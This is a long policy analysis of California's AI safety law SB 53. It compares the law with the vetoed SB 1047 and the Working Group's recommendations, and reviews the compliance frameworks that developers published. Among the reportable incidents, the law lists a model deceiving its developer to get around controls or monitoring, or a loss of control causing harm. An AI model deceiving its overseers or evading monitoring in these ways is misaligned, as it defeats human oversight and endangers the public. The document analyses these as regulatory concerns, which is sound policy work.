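The case for "verify" comes mainly from the history of oil companies and climate change. In 1968, the Stanford Research Institute told the American Petroleum Institute, the trade body that had commissioned its work, that rising carbon dioxide could warm the planet, melt ice caps and raise sea levels. It considered a 25 per cent increase in carbon dioxide by 2000 realistic. ExxonMobil researchers later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, according to work that Bommasani and colleagues cite.

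In public, ExxonMobil called climate projections uncertain or speculative. In 1980, the American Petroleum Institute published *Two Energy Futures*, a booklet that favoured expanding fossil fuels and misrepresented prominent scientists' views on the climate. Six months earlier, the Stanford engineer John Laurmann had told the institute's own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The companies eventually faced lawsuits over what they had concealed. The Stern Review, which the British government commissioned, estimated that unchecked climate change could cost 5 to 20 per cent of GDP a year, against about 1 per cent for cutting emissions.

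The Working Group concluded that the companies' simulations had been worth acting on before most of the harm appeared, and that independent assessors could have given policymakers the evidence that the companies played down. The second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because independent academics had reached similar projections at the time, and governments had access to much of the evidence but did little with it. The report's account of tobacco has the same problem. Researchers published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, yet the first federal rule, in 1966, required only the one-line warning on cigarette packets that the companies had lobbied for.

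AI differs from both cases in a way that helps the Working Group's argument. A climate scientist could measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission, but nobody outside an AI company can test its unreleased models unless the company agrees.

The Working Group also described pesticides, building codes and seat belts as cases where regulation had worked well. In all three, the government decides what counts as safe enough. California's building standards limit the height of a household step to 7.5 inches, and the federal government has required seat belts in new cars since 1968. These are substantive duties, while the report mostly recommends ways of obtaining information. The difference is defensible, because building codes took much trial and error to develop and AI regulation has barely begun. But the examples make disclosure look like a first stage of regulation, to be followed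 by safety standards.

### What the Working Group recommended

Public disclosure would cover how developers obtain training data, manage risks, protect their models from theft and test them before release, and how people use the models afterwards. A developer would have to say how much time and access outside testers had, whether it paid them and whether it restricted what they could publish. Some details, such as unfixed security flaws, would first go only to those able to fix them. The Working Group thought companies could reveal much more with little added burden, because they already collect much of this information and their competitors already know some of it.

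Third-party evaluation means testing by people with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. Outsiders are more numerous and more varied than a company's staff, and they have less reason to play down a problem. But companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so someone who finds a flaw risks losing access to the model or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour like the one for computer security researchers. The Working Group supported the idea and also wanted a way to pass findings to every affected company, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

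Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, but a developer that ignores its own safety policy may not have broken any law. The Working Group therefore suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports about a wider range of risks. Arnold and colleagues wanted to protect warnings about public safety even when the conduct broke neither the law nor company policy.

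Adverse-event reporting already exists for vaccine side effects and aviation safety. In the Working Group's version, developers would have to report certain harmful events, and users could report them voluntarily. A government agency could spot patterns across reports that no single company would see. Companies and doctors often fail to report events even when the law requires it. NASA, which runs the US aviation reporting system, encourages honesty by keeping reports confidential. For catastrophic risks, the system would also need to collect near misses, because a report filed after an engineered pandemic has begun is of limited use.

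The last recommendation concerned thresholds, which determine whom these duties cover. A threshold can be based on the developer's size, the money or compute used to build the model, the model's test results, or its effect on the world, such as its number of users. Test results and use indicate danger better than compute does, but they come later, and experts do not agree on how to measure them. Like Heim and Koessler, the Working Group saw compute as a first filter and advised against using it alone. It also wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a company had crossed a threshold. It opposed general measures of a company's size, such as head count, because a small company can build a powerful model. SB 53 nevertheless later used revenue to single out large developers.

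### Who could do the verifying?

Public disclosure relies on trust, because the developer writes the account and chooses what to emphasise. The same is true of a developer's own incident reports. Evaluators, whistleblowers and users who report harm can compare the developer's account with what they find. For that, they need things that a published document cannot give them:

| Who checks | What they could check | What they need besides disclosure |
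|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | How a released model behaves | Permission to test it and protection from legal action |
| Evaluators working before release | The developer's own test results | Early access to the model and enough time |
| Employees and contractors | Whether the company does what it says | Protection from retaliation and somewhere to report |
| Users | Harm after release | A reporting system open to the public |
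| A state agency | Reported incidents and their causes | Expert staff and legal authority to follow them up |
| Operators of computing facilities | How much compute a developer used | Records of the developer's computing use |

Early access is the largest gap. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out that the draft left out third-party risk assessments before release, such as those by the UK AI Security Institute (CDT, 2025). The final version still treats permission as the main obstacle, since most major models are already available to the public in some form. But permission doesn't help outsiders test a model that a company has not released or uses only internally. The Working Group called oversight of companies' internal testing critical, but its safe harbour would not give outsiders access.

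Several commenters doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI. The Working Group agreed that a reporting system needs enough staff to read the reports, and suggested that states could use the technical expertise of federal AI institutions. Without enough staff and expertise, more disclosure could even strengthen the companies' position. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* calls this danger "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply.

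*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) is about federal agencies, but a state that depends on developers for technical knowledge is vulnerable to the same pressure.

Even with full access, verification also can't settle whether a developer's testing was adequate. Suppose the developer in the earlier example publishes its plan to have two biologists question a model for an afternoon, an employee confirms that the session took place, and an outside evaluator repeats it with the same result. Everything the developer said is true, but nobody has decided whether an afternoon was enough. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that. Bommasani and colleagues hoped that disclosure would help governments see whether they needed to do more, but they did not say who should set an acceptable level of risk, or when.

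### Too cautious or too eager?

Some critics thought the Working Group gave lawmakers too little to act on. Jonathan Mehta Stein, chair of the advocacy group California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said the draft mainly urged the state to wait and see (CalMatters, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had supported SB 1047, called the draft progress but wanted more specific proposals. Stein's description is unfair, because the report warns that the costs of inaction are "extremely high" if the most pessimistic analysts are right. But he was right that the draft gave little direction, and the final version still left most of the difficult choices to legislators.

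CDT supported the focus on transparency but warned of "transparency-washing", in which companies make disclosures that take little effort and change nothing. It asked for enough scientific detail for independent experts to repeat a developer's tests, and for an explanation of how the developer decides that a model is safe enough to release. The Working Group replied that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and governments put pressure on companies, and that a concrete plan for using the information would help, but it did not supply one.

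A month before the draft appeared, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had raised a more basic objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent governments from collecting that evidence, and that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had used such demands to delay action. Their targets included Newsom's veto message and an earlier paper in which Bommasani, Li and others said that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. The Working Group's report largely meets this objection, because it recommends disclosure in order to gather evidence and cites the same two industries as warnings. It does not specify what standard of evidence a stricter law would have to meet.

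Casper and colleagues also criticised the earlier paper for not disclosing the commercial affiliations of five of its authors, including Li and Percy Liang, who was later a senior adviser to the Working Group. The paper now has a general note that some of its authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note doesn't name the companies. The California report also lists only university affiliations for Li and Liang. This doesn't show that commercial interests shaped the report's advice, but the Working Group should have been more open about its own conflicts, since it asks companies to be open about theirs.

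Other commenters thought the Working Group was too hard on the industry. They objected to the comparison with tobacco and oil because AI companies had voluntarily published safety frameworks and test results. The Working Group answered that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies, and that it was too early to know whether they would keep their public promises. CDT had already pointed to companies that were becoming less transparent under competitive pressure. The Bay Area Council's *Newsom-Appointed Group Releases Draft Report on AI* warned against "onerous and excessive regulations", but this was a general position from a business group that had supported the veto.

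The First Amendment was a more specific obstacle, because a law that makes a company publish something compels it to speak. The Working Group noted that courts are more likely to uphold such a law if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is reasonable. A law that requires a developer to list the tests it ran is therefore more likely to be upheld than one that requires it to publish its opinion of how likely a catastrophe is, although the public might learn more from the opinion.

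Much of the industry's reaction was friendly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, praised the draft's attention to existing laws, and Anthropic called transparency a potentially "low-cost, high-impact" way to gather evidence. Wiener also welcomed the draft, and CalMatters reported in March that his office was considering which of its recommendations to put into SB 53. Anthropic cited "trust but verify" again in September when it endorsed the bill.

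## What does SB 53 require, and what does it leave to the developer?

SB 53 turned much of the Working Group's advice on disclosure into law but left out most of its advice on outside checks. The final text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires the largest developers to write a frontier AI framework covering ten topics and to comply with it. How strict the framework is depends almost entirely on the developer.

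The law has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, and they must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. A large frontier developer, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework, summarise its risk assessments and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

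### The ten topics

| Topic | What the law fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | The developer must explain how it incorporates national, international and industry standards | Which standards to use, and how closely to follow them |
| Capability thresholds | The thresholds must concern catastrophic risk as the law defines it | Where each threshold lies, and which tests to run |
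| Safeguards | The developer must explain how it applies them in light of its test results | Which safeguards to use, and how strong they must be |
| Decisions to release a model or use it extensively in-house | The developer must explain how it reviews its tests and safeguards when it decides | How much risk is acceptable, and whether a bad result stops the release |
| Outside assessors | The developer must explain its approach to using them | Whom to hire, how much access to give and, arguably, whether to use any |
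| Updates to the framework | The developer must review the framework every year | What else triggers an update, and when a changed model needs a new report |
| Security of unreleased weights | The account must cover threats from insiders and outsiders | How skilled an attacker the security should withstand |
| Critical safety incidents | The law defines them and sets reporting deadlines | How to detect them and how to respond |
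| Internal governance | The developer must have practices to make sure it carries out the framework | Who is responsible, and who can stop a release |
| Internal use of models | The account must cover models that get around human oversight | Which tests and limits apply inside the company |

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could write that it uses no outside assessors and still comply.

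The definitions probably set a minimum. The law defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document that described no tests or safeguards would arguably not be a framework. But the minimum is low, since even the earlier example of two biologists and one afternoon is a way of assessing the risk of biological weapons. SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging whether such a plan was good enough, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

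The law also sets a minimum size for a catastrophe but no limit on its probability. If a developer estimates that releasing a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident, SB 53 has no standard for deciding whether that is too high. None of the ten topics requires the developer to make such an estimate or to state the largest risk it would accept.

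A developer's safety framework can also leave out the decision rule, which sets what the developer will do in response to test results. The developer must explain how it reviews its tests and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but it does not have to promise to withhold a model that fails its tests.

### Changing the framework and redacting it

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law does not define an adequate justification. A developer can therefore weaken its framework openly, for example on the grounds that a competitor has released a similar model with fewer tests.

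The 30 days seem to run from the change, so the developer could apply a weaker rule before anyone outside the company could read it. A court might decide that the old version binds the developer until it publishes the new one, but the text contains no such rule.

Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted protocol on request. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no such right, although the five-year rule preserves the evidence for a lawsuit.

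### Reports on each model

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report is closer to a product label than a safety assessment. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses, and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use.

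SB 53 requires the developer to state any "generally applicable" restrictions on the use of its model, such as a term of service that forbids customers to use it for weapons research, but does not require the developer to have any. The phrase "generally applicable" also seems to exclude terms that the developer negotiates with a single customer. Stating a restriction does not oblige the developer to enforce it, unless the developer's framework says that it will.

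A large frontier developer must also publish summaries of the risk assessments it did under its framework, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow the framework. It can put these in a system card, the document many developers already publish about a model's abilities and limits. How good the summaries are depends on the framework, because a developer that promises few tests will have few to summarise.

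The report is due only when the developer makes a model available to others. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as a release. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing anything about it.

### Reports to the state

Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months, unless they set another "reasonable schedule" and notify Cal OES in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand the full assessment or to order a developer to stop using a model.

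All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents. The law lists four kinds:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

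SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, can happen without anyone suffering harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft.

The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES only has to review developers' reports. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the Governor and Legislature an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. It may let developers comply with a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule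 is at least substantially equivalent.

### Employees, false statements and penalties

The new whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of SB 53, or about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. As the Working Group had suggested, they can report such a danger even if no law has been broken. The protection also covers warnings about models below the compute threshold, as under SB 1047.

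A large frontier developer must let these employees report anonymously, update them every month on its investigation and pass the reports to its officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

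California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct. The Working Group had worried that a company could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large frontier developer not to follow its framework, so an engineer outside the safety team who reports such a failure can now rely on the general law.

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bans large frontier developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A company could therefore be in breach if an executive sincerely but carelessly announced that it had finished all its tests.

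Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect them. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, the maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a developer that skips the same promised test for five models may have committed one violation or five.

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if it fails to do so.

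### How the bill changed between July and September

For its first few months, SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and a provision for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. CalCompute remains in the final law but depends on future funding. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported that Wiener added the safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports in July, after the Working Group had published its final report. He summed up the difference from SB 1047 as "No liability", meaning that developers would not be liable under the bill for harm their models caused.

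The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then made the bill stricter. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, set out the amendments Wiener had accepted. The most important required an independent audit every year from 2030, a date meant to give the new AI auditing industry four years to grow.

Bennett defended the audits by comparing self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. The audits would have solved only part of that problem. Under the drafted clause, an auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol and whether any passage was too unclear to determine compliance, but not whether the protocol was adequate. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a short summary, and the developer would have kept the full report.

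By September the audits had gone, along with much of the detail. The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", without saying which opponent had asked for which cut. The trade groups' July letter, from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, matches many of the changes:

| July, with the committee's amendments | Final law | What the coalition asked for in July |
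|---|---|---|
| A protocol "in specific detail", including what the developer will do at each threshold | A description of the developer's approach to each topic | More general disclosures |
| A transparency report with the reasoning behind the release | Summaries, which can go in a system card | Existing model cards with a high-level summary |
| Outside testers' access, independence and any restrictions on them | The extent of their involvement | A mention of outside assessments, if any |
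| Published assessments of internal use | Confidential summaries to Cal OES | Wider protection for confidential information |
| Power for the Attorney General to redefine "large developer" | Yearly advice from the Department of Technology to the Legislature | No unchecked power for the Attorney General |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors and unpaid advisers | Protection for certain employees only | Contractors kept out of the definition of "employee" |
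| A flat ban on misleading statements | An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | A ban on intentional or reckless statements only |
| Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits | Nothing on audits |

The coalition probably said nothing about audits because it was commenting on the text of 8 July, before the committee added them. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows how the bill's official summary changed, and suggests that legislators cut the audits one version before they replaced the "safety and security protocol" with the "frontier AI framework". Somebody presumably objected to the audits between their addition and their removal, but the published letters do not show who.

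The Legislature dropped contractors from the new protection altogether, going further than the coalition had asked. In its July letter, the coalition objected to calling contractors employees but suggested a new category, "covered person", that would have protected both. The committee pointed out that dropping contractors excludes auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses), who are among the outsiders most likely to see a problem.

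Legislators also narrowed the range of incidents that developers must report. The July version of the bill would have covered any theft of model weights, whether or not someone was hurt, and the first time a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The Working Group had wanted reports of near misses, and these two provisions would have supplied many of them.

The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, as the San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. But the $10 million had applied only to a repeated violation that was knowing and created a serious danger. A first violation of that kind already carried a maximum of $1 million. For minor mistakes, such as publishing a document late, the maximum rose from $10,000 to $1 million, and developers lost a 30-day chance to correct a first mistake without penalty.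 A court should still keep the penalty for a late document small, because the amount depends on severity.

Legislators loosened the rest of the bill, giving developers more freedom over what to promise, but made the duty to keep those promises more explicit. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish their protocols. The final text adds "comply with" and lists failure to comply as a separate ground for a penalty.

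The Assembly passed the final version on 12 September. The Senate agreed the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). This vote is a better measure of support for the safety provisions than the unanimous vote on the earlier bill.

### Where the companies stood

Anthropic was the only major frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. In its letter, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it thought had spoiled SB 1047. It also argued that, without the bill, competition might lead developers to cut back their safety programmes and publish less about them. With SB 53, it wrote, "all covered models will be legally held to this standard". The standard it meant was the set of practices that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted. This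 overstates the law's effect, because each large developer must meet only its own standard and can lower it by publishing a justification.

The committee's September list of supporters and opponents includes neither OpenAI nor Meta. OpenAI had complained that regulation was "stifling innovation". Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described this complaint as even weaker once the bill no longer required audits and covered only the state's biggest technology companies.

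The trade groups remained opposed, though some were open to a deal. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group rejected the bill outright. In July, the Chamber of Progress had attacked SB 53 for a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it further. They welcomed the September changes but wanted 60 days to correct violations, more flexibility in reporting incidents and a clear statement that developers are not responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified. They also argued that the bill's coverage should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million therefore moved the bill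 further from what they had asked for.

### How closely the law follows the Working Group

Wiener and the bill's supporters presented SB 53 as the Working Group's advice put into law. That description fits incident reporting best, since the law combines compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public, as the group had proposed. It also fits the protection for employees who warn of dangers even when no law has been broken. Public frameworks and transparency reports follow the group's advice to make developers explain how they manage risk, although SB 53 does not require developers to disclose how people use a model after its release.

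SB 53 follows the Working Group's recommendations least closely on outside checks. The group wanted legal protection for independent researchers who test released models, but SB 53 provides none. The group also wanted details of outside testers' access and independence, but a developer can satisfy SB 53 by stating how much they were involved. The committee acknowledged that the audits had reflected the group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

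Lawmakers followed only half of the group's advice on coverage, because they paired the compute threshold with the kind of company-size test the group had opposed. The trade groups also objected to the size test, citing DeepSeek.

### The two bills, duty by duty

| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
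| Standard of safety | Reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm | None |
| Written plan | A protocol whose protections, if they worked, would satisfy reasonable care | A framework on ten topics, with content the developer chooses |
| Following the plan | Required | Required |
| Security | Protection strong enough for the risks, in place before training | A description of the developer's security practices |
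| Shutdown | Ability to shut down every copy the developer controls | No duty |
| Release | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed with a transparency report |
| Internal use | The same assessment and ban as for release, with exceptions such as testing | Confidential summaries of any risk assessments |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Yearly statement to the state | Signed by a senior officer | None |
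| Incidents | Report to the Attorney General within 72 hours | Report to Cal OES within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Must identify and assess large customers | No duty |
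| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent, and only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with or without harm |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because a large frontier developer can owe a penalty as soon as it breaks its own framework, before any harm or imminent threat. This is useful for catastrophic risks, where a penalty after the event comes too late, but only if the framework contains commitments worth enforcing.

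SB 53 also solves much of the open-weight problem, because it sets no duty of care over copies that other people have modified. A developer that publishes its weights must disclose and follow its own plan and report the incidents it discovers, but it will often not know what other people do with the copies they download.

### Newsom's objections, a year later

SB 53 keeps the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised in SB 1047. It drops the training-cost test but applies its main duties only to companies with revenue above a high threshold, so a small firm with a dangerous model can be exempt from most of the law. The law does not cover specialised systems at all. In its findings, the Legislature conceded that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might need to pass another law.

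The worry about a false sense of security also applies to SB 53, perhaps more strongly. People who read that a company has complied with California's AI safety law may assume that somebody has checked whether its models are safe. The ban on misleading statements gives some protection, but a company can truthfully say it has followed its framework, however weak, without violating the ban.

Like SB 1047, SB 53 does not distinguish between models used in high-risk settings and models used for simple tasks. It is harder for the state to update than SB 1047, because no agency can reset the compute threshold. Developers can revise their frameworks as the technology changes. This gives the law some of the adaptability that Newsom wanted, but it leaves the updating to the companies.

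The Legislature did more to meet Governor Newsom's demand for evidence. It cited the Working Group's report in the law and followed the group's advice to use disclosure to gather more evidence.

Most of what Newsom disliked about SB 1047's targets remains in SB 53, which he signed. His decisions are consistent if he objected less to the crude threshold than to the duties attached to it. But his veto message also called for "severe consequences" for bad actors, and a maximum penalty of $1 million is not severe for companies that spend far more than that on training a single model.

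### Two developers under two laws

Suppose two large developers, A and B, have equally capable models and both worry about biological weapons. In its published plan, A promises three tests before release: three weeks of questioning by ten biologists, a second round with the model's safeguards removed, and a test by an outside laboratory. In its own plan, B promises one afternoon with two biologists. A completes the first two tests, falls behind schedule and releases its model without the third. B holds its afternoon session and releases its model. Each company truthfully reports what it did.

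Under SB 53, A has failed to comply with its framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. B has complied, provided that its framework covers the other topics. A's far more thorough testing of its model doesn't change either result.

If a small group then uses B's model to make a pathogen that kills 60 people, B must report the incident but still owes no penalty under SB 53 for its weak testing. The law leaves other legal claims untouched, so the victims' families could sue B for negligence under ordinary California law. They might use A's framework to show what a more careful company would have done. The families would face two problems that critics had raised about SB 1047, the difficulties with expert evidence and the lack of earlier cases, and they would have to pay for the lawsuit themselves.

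Under SB 1047, by contrast, A would have broken its protocol, and B would probably have fallen short of reasonable care. The yearly audit should have recorded both failures, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to act, though neither company would have owed a civil penalty before any harm or imminent threat.

After the deaths, a court could have compared B's single afternoon with A's weeks of testing. B could have faced damages and a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, or $10 million on a $100 million run. If the group had used A's model instead, the case would have depended on whether the missing test by the outside laboratory would have caught the danger. If so, A would probably have been liable. If not, A could have argued that its omission caused no harm and that its other tests amounted to reasonable care.

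SB 53 therefore gives a developer a reason to promise less. Each test that A adds to its framework is another promise it can break. A gains nothing under the law by adding the test, and it can run the test without promising to. A cautious lawyer would tell A to keep testing but publish a plan closer to B's. If A took the advice, its models would be no more dangerous, but the public would know less about its testing, and the state could no longer hold A to the tests it left out of the plan.

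A developer risks little money by promising a test it might miss. If it puts the chance of missing the test at 5 per cent, and assumes that the Attorney General would always sue and win the $1 million maximum, the expected penalty is $50,000, or 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. The embarrassment of a lawsuit might hurt it more. Developers also have reasons to promise a lot. Customers and employees may prefer a company with a serious plan, journalists can compare frameworks, and a developer that weakens its framework has to explain why in public. For a company that cares about its reputation for safety, these pressures may well outweigh the legal incentive to promise little, but they are weakest for companies that don't care about it.

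A can also avoid the penalty without becoming B. If it expects to miss the outside test, it can remove the test from its framework, release the model and publish the change with a reason within 30 days. Or it can write more vaguely from the start, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The trade groups had a fair reason to want some of this freedom, since a developer should not have to keep using an old safeguard after finding a better one. But a promise that allows every improvement may be too vague to enforce. The audits in the July bill would have identified passages too unclear to check, but the final law does not require anyone to do this.

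## What have developers written and changed under the law?

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so each company has to decide which of its safety promises to include. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document for the law and kept an older safety policy as a voluntary one. xAI turned its existing policy into its legal framework and removed the policy's numerical limits six months later.

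### Which document is legally binding?

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before the law took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sorts models into tiers by what they can do and describes Anthropic's safeguards and how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

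Anthropic said that it would use this document to comply with SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would stay voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the very worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence, and leaves SB 53's definition of the term to "separate compliance frameworks".

Many of Anthropic's most specific promises are in the voluntary policy. They include a report on its models' risks every three to six months, a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, and the conditions under which it would delay a model. Breaking one of these promises would violate SB 53's duty to comply only if the promise is also in the compliance framework. Claiming to keep a promise while breaking it could still violate the law's ban on misleading statements.

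OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) did not identify the document it had relied on until then. It called its older Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the new document applied the relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy the "baseline legal requirements" of SB 53 and of the European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law. It may define catastrophic risk differently, and it does not depend on a legal compute threshold. A dangerous model trained with too little compute for SB 53 to apply could therefore be covered by the voluntary Preparedness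 Framework but not by the binding *Frontier Governance Framework*.

xAI (2025) dated its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework 30 December 2025 and declared that it complied with SB 53. Much of the wording comes from the Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) had issued in August, before Newsom signed the law. By using one document for both purposes, xAI made its general safety policy enforceable.

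It is less clear which documents bind Google and Meta under SB 53. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and released version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. That version cites Anthropic's announcement about SB 53, but the citation does not establish that the framework is Google's document for the law. Meta was one of twelve developers with a safety policy in December 2025, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Meta's policy may not be the document that binds it under SB 53.

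### Thresholds, exceptions and rivals

The table compares three of these documents on biological weapons and on how each company handles dangerous models in general. Anthropic's column describes its voluntary policy, which the Attorney General could not enforce as the company's framework, unlike the other two documents.

| | Anthropic, voluntary policy, February 2026 | OpenAI, SB 53 framework, May 2026 | xAI (2026), SB 53 framework, June 2026 |
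|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to a novice, compared with the tools of 2021 | No level defined; xAI decides what risk is "acceptable" |
| When a model crosses it | Keep or improve existing safeguards and report on the remaining risk | No release until safeguards make the risk acceptable | No development, release or use unless the risk is acceptable |
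| Who may make exceptions | The chief executive and a senior safety officer judge whether to proceed | No exceptions stated; more detail on decisions is in the voluntary policy | None in the rules on accepting risk; trusted users may get fuller access |
| If a competitor goes ahead | Promises to delay may no longer apply | No clause | None in the rules on accepting risk |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar dangers, but OpenAI describes levels of capability in more detail, with three tiers each for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For instance, a model reaches the top cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having done so, as a precaution.

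In its framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" about the evidence. The framework does not match each tier with a set of safeguards or bar the release of a top-tier model, so two OpenAI experts could agree that a model had reached the top tier and still disagree about whether to release it. The framework mentions test scores that would signal a new tier but does not give them.

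Google's framework leaves a similar amount for the company to decide. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review of the April update, welcomed tighter security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. But it called the new section on governance "thin" and found little accountability to anyone outside the company.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model became dangerous before those safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that every developer be able to make a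 strong argument that its models are safe, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following all of its industry-wide recommendations alone.

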